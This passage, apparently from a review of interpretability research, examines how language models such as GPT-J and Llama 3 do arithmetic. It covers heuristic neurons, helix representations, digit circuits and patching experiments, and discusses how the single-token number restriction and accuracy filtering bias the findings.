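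The restriction affects multiplication the most. Because 32 × 32 = 1,024 is too large, every remaining problem has at least one factor of 31 or less. Of these problems, 79% have at least one single-digit factor, and 28% are multiplications by 1. Only 1,490 of the 8,100 ways to multiply two two-digit numbers remain. Conclusions about how Llama 3 multiplies, if based on these problems, apply mostly to multiplication by a single-digit number.

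The share of pairs kept depends on the starting range. With positive operands up to 300, 5,191 of 90,000 pairs (5.8%) have a product of at most 999. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports only 2,520 valid multiplication pairs. Counting each pair once regardless of order and excluding multiplication by 1 would give 2,543, so the study may have applied similar rules.

### Why division has so few different answers

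The restriction excludes no division problems, because dividing by a positive integer never makes a number larger. But the answers are very unevenly distributed. The integer quotient is 0 in exactly half of the pairs, because the divisor is larger than the number it divides. Quotients of 100 or more need a divisor below 10 and occur in only 0.45% of pairs.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tried to compensate by choosing operands that give as many different answers as possible. It used 200 problems for each operation and format, but the division problems had only about 96 different quotients in symbols, 163 in code and 164 in word problems. The study treats its division results with caution.

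The tokeniser allows the same quotients in all three formats, so it can't be why the symbol format had fewer. The likely cause is that the study kept only problems the model solved, and the model solved different problems in each format.

### Carries, long numbers, decimals and dates

The single-token restriction excludes some arithmetic however researchers choose their sample. In Llama 3, a carry out of the hundreds column always produces a fourth digit, as in 734 + 514 = 1248, and therefore a second token, so the restriction rules out every such problem. Problems with carries between the columns of a three-digit sum remain, but none requires the model to pass a carry from one token to another.

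The restriction also excludes all numbers from 1,000 upwards, including most populations and many prices. It excludes decimals, because the point separates the digits and so 3.47 takes at least three tokens. Most dates are excluded too. Llama 3 splits 2026 into `202` and `6`, so asking how many years separate 1987 and 2026 involves two multi-token numbers. GPT-2's tokeniser has single tokens for many recent years, but these are far above the unbroken range of single-token numbers that the GPT-J studies use.

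### Keeping only the problems a model solves

Nikankin and colleagues search for circuits using only problems that the model answers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark apply the same filter in their patching experiments, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applies it when selecting neurons. How many problems this removes depends heavily on the model. Nikankin and colleagues report the following accuracies for operands from 0 to 300 and single-token answers.

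| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The filter discards only 3% of addition problems for Llama 3 8B, which can hardly distort the result, but it discards 96% of subtraction problems for Pythia, so a circuit found this way describes how the model handles the remaining 4%. The range of operands also matters. GPT-J solved 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition problems, which have operands up to 99, although differences between the prompts may account for part of the gap.

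The two older models score high on division partly because many of the answers are 0. A model that always answered 0 would score about 50%. If GPT-J gets all the problems whose answer is 0 right, they make up 78% of the divisions it solves, and a random sample of solved divisions would mainly show how the model produces 0.

The format of the problems also affects which ones are kept. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Llama 3.2 1B solved 528 of the 2,520 multiplications (21%) when they were written in symbols, but 1,846 (73%) when written as Python code. A comparison between formats may therefore also compare different sets of problems.

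### Why researchers filter anyway

Suppose a model answers 226 − 68 with 168 instead of 158. The usual patching measure tracks only the correct answers to the two prompts, so it would leave out 168. A patch could therefore change the model's answer but have little effect on the measure.

Faithfulness is also easier to interpret on problems the model answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. This ratio is exactly 1 for the full model whenever its answer is right, so a circuit's score shows how much of the full model's success it reproduces. They add that filtering out problems the model gets wrong reduces noise and excludes components that don't contribute to correct answers. For similar reasons, Rai and colleagues study a task only in models that perform it reliably.

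Keeping only the problems a model solves correctly biases the sample towards whatever the mechanism does well. Suppose half the additions in a dataset involve a carry, and the model solves 40% of those and 95% of the rest. After filtering, only about 30% of the problems involve a carry. A circuit could then handle carries badly and still score well, and it might leave out the components that cause the errors.

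Filtering also limits what a probe can show. Nikankin and colleagues train their probes on problems the model answers correctly, so the correct answer and the model's answer are always the same number. If a probe finds 158 at the equals sign, we can't tell whether the model represents the true difference or only the token it is about to write. Problems the model gets wrong would distinguish these possibilities.

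Stolfo and colleagues instead raised accuracy by putting two solved examples in each prompt. Yan largely avoided the problem by studying a task that Llama 3 8B solves about 99% of the time.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then examine the problems the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compare 50 solved problems with 50 unsolved ones to look for the cause of errors. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines problems that a model solves in one format but not in another. Both tests start from neurons that the researchers selected using solved problems, so they can show that a known mechanism fails but are less likely to find a different mechanism that produces the wrong answer.

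### Separating the control from the bias

The benefits of the restriction, such as aligned positions and distinct answer tokens, come only from how numbers are tokenised. They don't require the sample to be full of small operands and zero quotients, or to contain no failures.

Researchers can correct those biases while keeping the single-token restriction. They can choose operands small enough that every sum fits in one token, and sample divisions by their quotient. They can also report accuracy for each kind of problem before filtering, and test the finished circuit on the problems they discarded. Better sampling can't add products of two large factors or problems that carry from one token to the next, because the restriction excludes them.

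It also cannot correct the choice of models. The arithmetic experiments in all three 2026 papers in the table of ranges used only Llama models with three-digit tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a similar analysis of models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, since people's methods for arithmetic depend on splitting a number into digits.

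## What have single-token studies found, and what depends on the restriction?

Researchers who study single-token arithmetic largely agree on how a model such as GPT-J or Llama 3 8B adds two numbers. Attention copies the operands to the last position of the prompt, and the MLPs there turn them into an answer. The researchers disagree about what those MLPs compute, with some describing a collection of simple rules and others a rotation or a set of separate digits. In nearly all the experiments, each operand starts as one vector and the answer is one token, so some findings might not hold in a model that splits 347 into three tokens.

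### From the operands to the last position

Stolfo and colleagues patched every attention block and MLP in GPT-J at every position of the prompt. They used 50 pairs of problems for each of the four operations and each of six wordings, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?". Patching had large effects in the first MLP at the operands and, at the last position, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

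In the control experiment with equal results, the late MLPs lost most of their effect, but the same attention layers still had the largest effects. This suggests that these layers carry the operands. The table gives the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect, on a logarithmic scale.

| Model and task | Results differ | Results equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
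| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

Pythia's late MLPs contributed little on three-operand problems before fine-tuning but became important after it, as the model's accuracy rose to about 40%. In GPT-J, the late MLPs also matter less when the model only has to find a number in the prompt. Their share was 8.7% for questions of this kind, such as how many apples Paul has, and 4.2% for factual questions, such as which country has Paris as its capital. The role of the late MLPs is therefore not just to output any number or any answer.

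Part of this account depends on single-token answers. When every number is one token, patching can't distinguish a component that represents the number 32 from one that only raises the probability of the token `32`. This applies to LLaMA and Goat too, because Stolfo and colleagues allowed only single-digit results for them. The data show that late MLPs determine the next token, but not whether they compute the whole of 578 when the next token is only `5`.

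The role of the first MLP depends on single-token operands. In GPT-J, this MLP receives only the embedding of the token at its own position, because attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel. It can process the whole number 25 because 25 is one token. If 25 were split into digits, no MLP could process the whole number until attention had combined information from both digits.

### A bag of heuristics

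Nikankin and colleagues asked what the late MLPs do with the operands. They first found a circuit in Llama 3 8B, using 100 problems per operation, and tested it on another 100. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. It contains only a few attention heads, each of which copies information from one operand or the operator to the last position. Linear probes could read the answer at that position from layer 16 onwards.

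They then patched individual neurons in the MLPs from that layer onwards. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, `158`, along with those of about 30 other answers. A neuron for results that end in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons could separate those three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a pattern a heuristic, and the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Direct heuristics respond to both operands and raise the logits of answers, while indirect ones respond to one operand and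 write information for later layers.

To classify the neurons, they listed the problems that activate each neuron most and compared them with the problems that fit each heuristic. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they assigned the neuron to that heuristic. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The figure partly depends on the list of heuristics, since a longer list gives each neuron more chances to match.

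Their ablations are better evidence that the heuristics matter. When they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero, accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In a second test, they removed neurons from the heuristics that should apply to each problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable heuristics left almost no correct answers at every stage of training they tested.

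They also looked for the cause of errors. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so a lack of heuristics was not the cause. However, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. The comparison covered only 100 problems.

The heuristics depend on the tokeniser in two ways. For direct heuristics, the classification multiplies a neuron's activation by how much the neuron promotes the correct answer's token, so every answer must have a token. The heuristics must also narrow a thousand possible answers to one in a single forward pass. A model with digit-level tokens chooses among ten digits at a time. On 226 − 68, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 could only help it choose `1` in the first pass, and a neuron for results that end in 8 would not help until the third. Such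 a model could still use heuristics, but probably fewer in each pass and with different patterns. This supports Nikankin and colleagues' caution about extending their conclusions to digit-level models.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how GPT-J represents operands. They ran the model on the numbers from 0 to 360, applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer, and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the vectors also moved along a roughly straight line.

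A curve that circles while it advances is a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vector of a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top},$$

where $B(a)$ contains $a$ itself and, for each period $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}.$$

The matrix $C$, fitted to the model, maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. Each pair represents a number as a point on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 27 and 97 fall at the same point.

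To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran the model on a problem with a first operand other than $a$ and replaced that operand's vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for $a$. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for $a$, and compared the helix with four alternatives: the actual vector for $a$, the nine directions along which the vectors vary most (their principal components), the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the effect in the best layer.

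| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
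| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

The helix reproduces 86% of the actual vector's effect for addition but 66% for multiplication by 1.5, which is less than the principal components reproduce. As Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge, the model must therefore use information about the number that the helix doesn't capture in some tasks.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by turning these dials, a method they call the Clock algorithm after earlier work on small transformers. For 27 + 64 = 91, the dial with period 10 stops at 1 and the dial with period 100 stops at 91. For 58 + 67 = 125, the dial with period 100 stops at 25, and the straight part of the helix distinguishes 25 from 125.

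"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" assigns each step of addition in GPT-J to particular components. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

Several measurements support this division. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum approximated the vector at the last position better than 27 principal components. Only 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled these neurons' inputs as combinations of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and the modelled values performed about 75% as well as the real ones.

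The main gap is the rotation itself. To get the sum's position on a dial from those of the operands, a model could use the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the network. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the sum's helix had less effect on the answer than in the other two models. They suggest that its different type of MLP may be the reason.

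The first step of the account requires single-token operands, because the helix has to be present at one position after the first layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B would need extra steps to collect the digits. A helix could still form once the digits are together. Štefánik and colleagues, for example, could read neighbouring chunks of long numbers in Llama 3.2 1B using wave-based probes.

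The choice of operands, not the tokeniser, imposes a further limit. Operands from 0 to 99 cover only one cycle of the wave with period 100, so they can't be used to check whether it repeats. The sums go up to 198 and cover almost two cycles.

### Digits inside single-token numbers

A token such as `347` doesn't show a model which digits it contains. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) nevertheless found signs that Llama 3 8B represents the digits separately.

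Their first evidence was that, in 5,000 additions of seven numbers, most of the model's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit of the answer. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a typical error would be 823 or 633, not 834. A model that stored only an approximate value would more often be off by one or two.

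They also asked Llama 3 which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. Accuracy was 94% when the ones digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If Llama 3 compared only the sizes of the numbers, it should be much more accurate on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 122.

They then trained probes to place each digit $d$ on a circle, at the point

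$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right).$$

The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers 3 onwards. With digits in most other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20%. A probe that represented the whole number as one of 2,000 positions on a single circle was correct less than 1% of the time.

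This result depends less on the restriction than the other results do, because Levy and Geva used numbers up to 2,000. In Llama 3, about half of these numbers are two tokens long. Even if the probes got every single-token number right, they would need to get about 82% of the two-token ones right to reach 91% overall. Mistral splits every number from 10 upwards into digits. In both models, the earlier digits can be read from the vector at a number's last token. The base-10 structure is more surprising in Llama 3, because Mistral receives the digits as separate tokens.

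Their causal test covered only Llama 3 and the numbers from 0 to 999, in prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they moved the representation of one digit to the opposite point on its circle, which should turn the tens digit of 375 from 7 to 2 and make the answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the ones. In about half of all cases, the answer was at least close to the target. A random number would match the target 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly affect the output. However, adding zero only requires the model to copy a number, so this test doesn't show that the model adds with these digit representations.

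### What a Fourier spectrum can and can't show

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J. Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and models that aren't transformers. They also found the peaks in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector and can't do arithmetic.

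Fu and colleagues counted how often each number token occurs in a body of text, and the spectrum of those counts had the same peaks, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. An embedding could therefore acquire the peaks just by reflecting how common each number is.

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period $T$ is necessary for a linear probe to read a number's remainder after division by $T$, but not sufficient. Their proof uses a simple construction. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ is the number of complete blocks of $T$ before it, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

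$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m.$$

If $T = 10$, $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, then 17 lies at 7.01 and 26 at 6.02, and numbers with the same last digit stay close together. If $B$ is 1 instead, 17 and 26 both lie at 8, and no probe can distinguish their last digits. The total strength of the period-10 waves is the same in both cases because it depends only on $A$.

Trained models differ in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at 10, but a linear probe read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a kappa of 85% and did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

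They also changed the training text to find out where readable remainders come from. When they replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often each number occurs, the peaks remained but the probes fell to chance. When they moved number sequences into unrelated texts, the probes became much less accurate. Limiting each training sequence to two numbers also weakened the probes for 5 and 10, but a limit of eight had little effect. Transformers evidently learn remainders from the words and numbers around a number, whereas the peaks depend only on how often each number occurs.

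This makes spectral peaks in a model's embeddings weaker evidence that the model uses rotation. The spectrum therefore adds little to Kantamneni and Tegmark's case beyond suggesting which periods to try, but they have better evidence, since replacing an operand's vector with the helix changed GPT-J's answer.

Analysing the spectrum of the number embeddings also requires single-token numbers, because a digit-level model has embeddings for only ten digits. Fu and colleagues report that probes of pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, even for multi-token numbers. But these remainders depend only on the last digit, which is always part of the last token, so a probe could recover them even if the model had never combined the tokens. Remainders after division by 3 would be a stricter test, since they depend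 on every digit.

### Computation at the last position

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little communication between positions Llama 3 8B needs, mainly when adding three numbers from 0 to 100. They replaced each position's vector after the first 15 layers with its average over problems that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The vector at `27` then still identifies 27 but contains no information about the other operands. They let only the last position read from the operands, and only in the next two layers. The remaining layers had to produce the answer without further information.

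This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. With two operands, the figure was 85% for addition, 99% for subtraction, 71% for multiplication and 89% for division. Pythia kept only 62% of its correct additions and GPT-J only 65%, although the last position could read from the operands over seven or eight layers.

Five of the 64 attention heads in Llama 3's two reading layers did enough of the copying for 95.5% accuracy on three-number additions. Three of the five attend to the first, second and third operand respectively, so Llama 3 can add three numbers without first adding two of them at an earlier position.

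Yan located the same handover in additions of two numbers with up to three digits. When Yan copied the last position's vector from one problem into another, the model never gave the first problem's answer if the copy was made at layer 16 or earlier, and always gave it if the copy was made at layer 17 or later. Removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or more, while removing it from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to almost zero. Yan counts layers from 1 and Mamidanna and colleagues count from 0, so Yan's layer 17 is the second of their two reading layers. Yan's text puts the attention boundary one layer earlier than the table does, but the table fits both experiments.

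The long delay in communication between positions, until layer 15, depends heavily on single-token operands. If Mamidanna and colleagues applied the same averaging to Gemma 2 on 347 + 231, the vector at `7` would identify a 7 but contain nothing about the 3 and 4 before it. The averaging would erase any assembly of 347 in those layers, and the last position would have to collect all six digits. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 assembles split words in its early layers. If models assemble split numbers there too, a digit-level model can't delay all communication between positions until halfway through its layers. Mamidanna and colleagues describe their dependence on a "cooperative" tokeniser as their biggest limitation.

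A multi-token answer would also complicate the end of the process, because after writing `5`, Gemma 2 has to produce `7` at a new position and may need to read from the operands again. Yan notes that the sharp boundary may not hold in such cases.

### Editing one digit of a single-token answer

Yan also tried to change one digit of the answer after the handover. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted a direction associated with a tens digit of 2 from the vector at the last position and added one associated with a 5. This worked when Yan had learned both directions from sums with the same hundreds digit, but generally failed with directions from sums with a different hundreds digit.

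However, Yan found that the directions for the ten tens digits keep nearly the same arrangement relative to each other but rotate together when the hundreds digit changes. Rotating the failed directions to match the new hundreds digit made the edits work almost as well as using directions learned for that hundreds digit. Random rotations and rotations meant for another hundreds digit did not help.

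This dependence on the hundreds digit may come from single-token answers. Llama 3 has to produce `453` as one token, and the change from `423` to `453` need not point in the same direction as the change from `723` to `753`. In a digit-level model, a tens digit of 5 is the same output token whatever the hundreds digit is. The directions for different hundreds digits became less similar closer to the output, with average similarity falling from 0.87 at layer 17 to 0.68 at layer 28, which gives this explanation some support. Running the same experiment on a digit-level model would test it properly.

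### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

The restricted model of Mamidanna and colleagues worked for prompts such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is" but failed on almost every word problem and Python program. Llama 3 may use a different mechanism for those tasks, or it may need to move more information between token positions to interpret the question before it starts the same calculation.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* supports the second explanation. It identified the most important late neurons separately for symbols, code and word problems in three Llama models. The three sets overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, replacing the other late neurons' activations with their averages preserved nearly all of the model's performance, while removing the shared neurons caused a rapid decline.

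Stolfo and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind in GPT-J. They compared the 400 most important dimensions of the layer 19 MLP output across tasks. Arithmetic problems in numerals and in number words shared 50% of these dimensions, compared with 9.8% expected by chance. Arithmetic and finding a number in the prompt shared only 22% to 23%.

The 2026 study also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. But the test doesn't establish where the failure begins. The copied activations come from a run with the same operands, and from late layers at the position where the model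 writes the answer, so they may already contain the finished answer. Copying them would then correct the output even if the original failure was in reading the question.

The shared neurons' roles are also only partly the same across the three formats. On average, 30.6% of these neurons belonged to exactly the same families of heuristics in all three, compared with 53.9% for addition. With partial matches included, the overlap was 0.64, which is well above chance.

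Single-token answers make this comparison possible, but they mean that the study varied the question much more than the answer. It shows that Llama 3 can use the same late neurons for different kinds of text, but not that it would use them for an answer that spans several tokens.

### Coarse and fine pathways in Claude

Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives another description of addition, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* summarises as two pathways, one for coarse and one for fine-grained numerical processing. For 27 + 64, the coarse pathway could place the answer near 90 while the fine one determines that it ends in 1, which together give 91.

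Whether the Haiku result is a single-token result depends on its tokeniser, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Levy and Geva state that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a token for every integer from 0 to 999, and Buckley's test on Claude 3 also pointed to tokens of up to three digits. Haiku's tokeniser probably encodes two-digit operands as single tokens too, but this is an inference from related models.

Dividing information into coarse and fine parts is useful when a model has to write `91` in one step. A digit-level model would need mainly the coarse part to write `9`, and could leave the last digit until the next pass. It would still need some precision near a boundary, since 27 + 62 = 89 and 27 + 63 = 90 start with different digits.

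### Heuristics, rotation or digits?

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because they describe the model at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues describe single neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vector space that the neurons read from and write to, and Levy and Geva describe what a probe can recover from that space.

A neuron that responds near one point on the helix's period-10 circle will be active for results with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic. A neuron that responds to the period-100 circle, or to the straight part of the helix, could be active for a range of results. The shared neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B are consistent with this. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* assigns 808 of them to digit patterns in the result, 596 to remainders and 387 to ranges, with some neurons in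 more than one group. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic components of this kind, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

The digit circles and the helix also overlap. The last digit of a number is its position on the dial with period 10. For the tens digit, the circle of Levy and Geva is a stepped version of the dial with period 100. It puts 47 at 144 degrees, the same as 40, while the smooth dial puts 47 at 169 degrees. The two angles differ by at most about 32 degrees, so a probe designed for one could do fairly well on the other. The helix can also explain many of the errors that Levy and Geva observed. If the dial with period 10 is right but the rest of the helix is slightly off, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10.

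The main disagreement is whether models add with many separately memorised rules, as Nikankin and colleagues conclude, or with a general method, as Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude. To decide between them, researchers would need to isolate the step that turns the two operand helices into one for the sum, which nobody has done in these models. That step might consist of many neurons that each work for some combinations of operands, so each neuron could look like a heuristic even though together they carry out a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a result of this kind for one-layer transformers, whose MLPs approximate an integral by adding up the outputs of many neurons.

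However, rotation can't fully explain arithmetic. The helix was weaker for multiplication and division, and nearly half of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B served only one operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced individual components in GPT-J with operands below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues focused on Llama 3 8B and included three-digit operands. The sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, so models may differ in how much they rely on rotation.

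## Do the findings hold for models with other tokenisers?

The findings on single-token arithmetic come mainly from GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3, which all have tokens for three-digit numbers. Researchers have repeated parts of this work on models that tokenise each digit separately, but mostly with one-digit answers or by studying only the first digit of longer answers.

### Single-digit answers in LLaMA 7B

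Stolfo and colleagues tested the digit-level LLaMA 7B with one-digit results only. They calculated the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect as

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_{\text{late}} \log(\mathrm{IE}+1)}{\sum_{\text{all}} \log(\mathrm{IE}+1)},$$

where IE is the indirect effect of patching one MLP, and the upper sum covers the second half of the network at the last position. LLaMA's share fell from 36.1% to 7.5% when the two problems had the same result, much as in GPT-J. Information therefore seems to take the same route from the operands to the answer in both models.

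However, the restriction removes almost everything that distinguishes a digit-level model. With positive operands, only 36 additions and 23 multiplications have a one-digit result, and their operands also have one digit. In 3 + 5 = 8, LLaMA doesn't have to assemble an operand from several digits, carry, or write a second digit. It solved 100% of both the additions and the multiplications, but there are so few that it could have memorised them. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers with several digits.

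### Finding neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* tests longer numbers in four models. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B have tokens for three-digit numbers, while Gemma 2 9B splits them into digits. The researchers asked whether separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of an answer.

They generated 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions with three-digit operands and results. Each prompt began with a solved example, and no problem involved a carry, so each digit of the answer depended on only one pair of operand digits. They sorted the problems by that pair. For the units, 347 + 231 belongs with 217 + 651, because both contain 7 + 1. Each neuron then received a Fisher score for each digit position:

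$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of problems with digit pair $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those problems, and $\mu$ is its mean over all problems. A high score means that the activation changes with the digit pair but varies little among problems that share it.

The researchers assigned a neuron to a digit's group if its score exceeded a threshold. They tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the one that worked best for each group. In Llama 3 8B these were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds. A score of 0.6 means the digit pair accounts for 0.6/1.6, or about 38%, of the variation in the neuron's activation. A neuron unrelated to the units would reach about 5% by chance, since 55 digit pairs add without a carry.

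Together the groups contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of the neurons per layer for a faithful circuit. The two figures measure different things, because a Fisher score shows that a neuron responds to certain digits, not that the answer depends on it. The groups overlap by less than 2% only at thresholds of 0.7 or more, which are stricter than the best thresholds for the units and tens.

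### Changing one digit of the answer

To test whether the groups affect the answer, the researchers patched them one at a time. They used 200 pairs of problems that shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other. For example, the model runs on 123 + 456 = 579 with one group's activations replaced by those from 123 + 562 = 685. If the groups work independently, patching the units group should give 575, the tens group 589 and the hundreds group 679.

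The flip rate is the share of problems in which the model's answer changes to exactly the intended number. The table gives the rates for pairs that differ in the second operand.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
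| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

A patch that disrupted the model at random would almost never produce the intended number, so these rates are strong evidence that the groups influence particular digits. Each group also serves as a control for the other two. Patching the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B added 46 percentage points to the probability of the answer in which only the hundreds digit was changed, but less than one point to the probability of each answer in which only the units or only the tens digit was changed.

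The separation is far from complete, though. When the researchers patched the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, but the intended answer gained only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer with both the units and the tens changed, and about 30 went to answers in which at least one digit came from neither problem's result.

The tens group has the lowest flip rate in both Llama models. Yan found that edits to the tens digit in Llama 3 8B depend on the hundreds digit, which may explain this. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the two answers always have different hundreds digits, so the patched tens neurons may carry a signal that fits the wrong hundreds digit.

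Llama 3 70B fails in a different way. Patching its units group lowered the probability of the original answer by only 37 percentage points, so the model often still gave that answer. The selected neurons may only partly determine each digit in the larger model.

### Where is the carry?

The researchers then tested whether a digit's group also passes on a carry. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 and patched in the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer should become 572 if the group contained only the units digit, or 582 if it also passed on the carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Patching in the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 likewise favoured 528, the answer without the carry, over 628.

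The researchers conclude that Llama 3 8B probably handles carries separately. But their selection method makes this result more likely, because they chose the neurons using problems without carries. A neuron that becomes active only when the units add up to 10 or more would never have scored highly. The test shows that the selected groups mostly don't pass on carries, but it doesn't locate the carry.

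In *The Lookahead Limitation*, the same patch on Gemma 2 9B's tens neurons instead raised the hundreds digit by one. So while the tens neurons in Llama 3 8B mainly change the tens digit of the answer, those in Gemma, which hasn't reached that digit yet, supply the carry.

### Are heuristic neurons parts of digit circuits?

*Modular Arithmetic* also proposes a way to reconcile digit circuits with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that is active when the answer is even depends only on the units digit, and one that is active for answers from 900 to 999 depends only on the hundreds digit. Each neuron could be part of the circuit for its digit.

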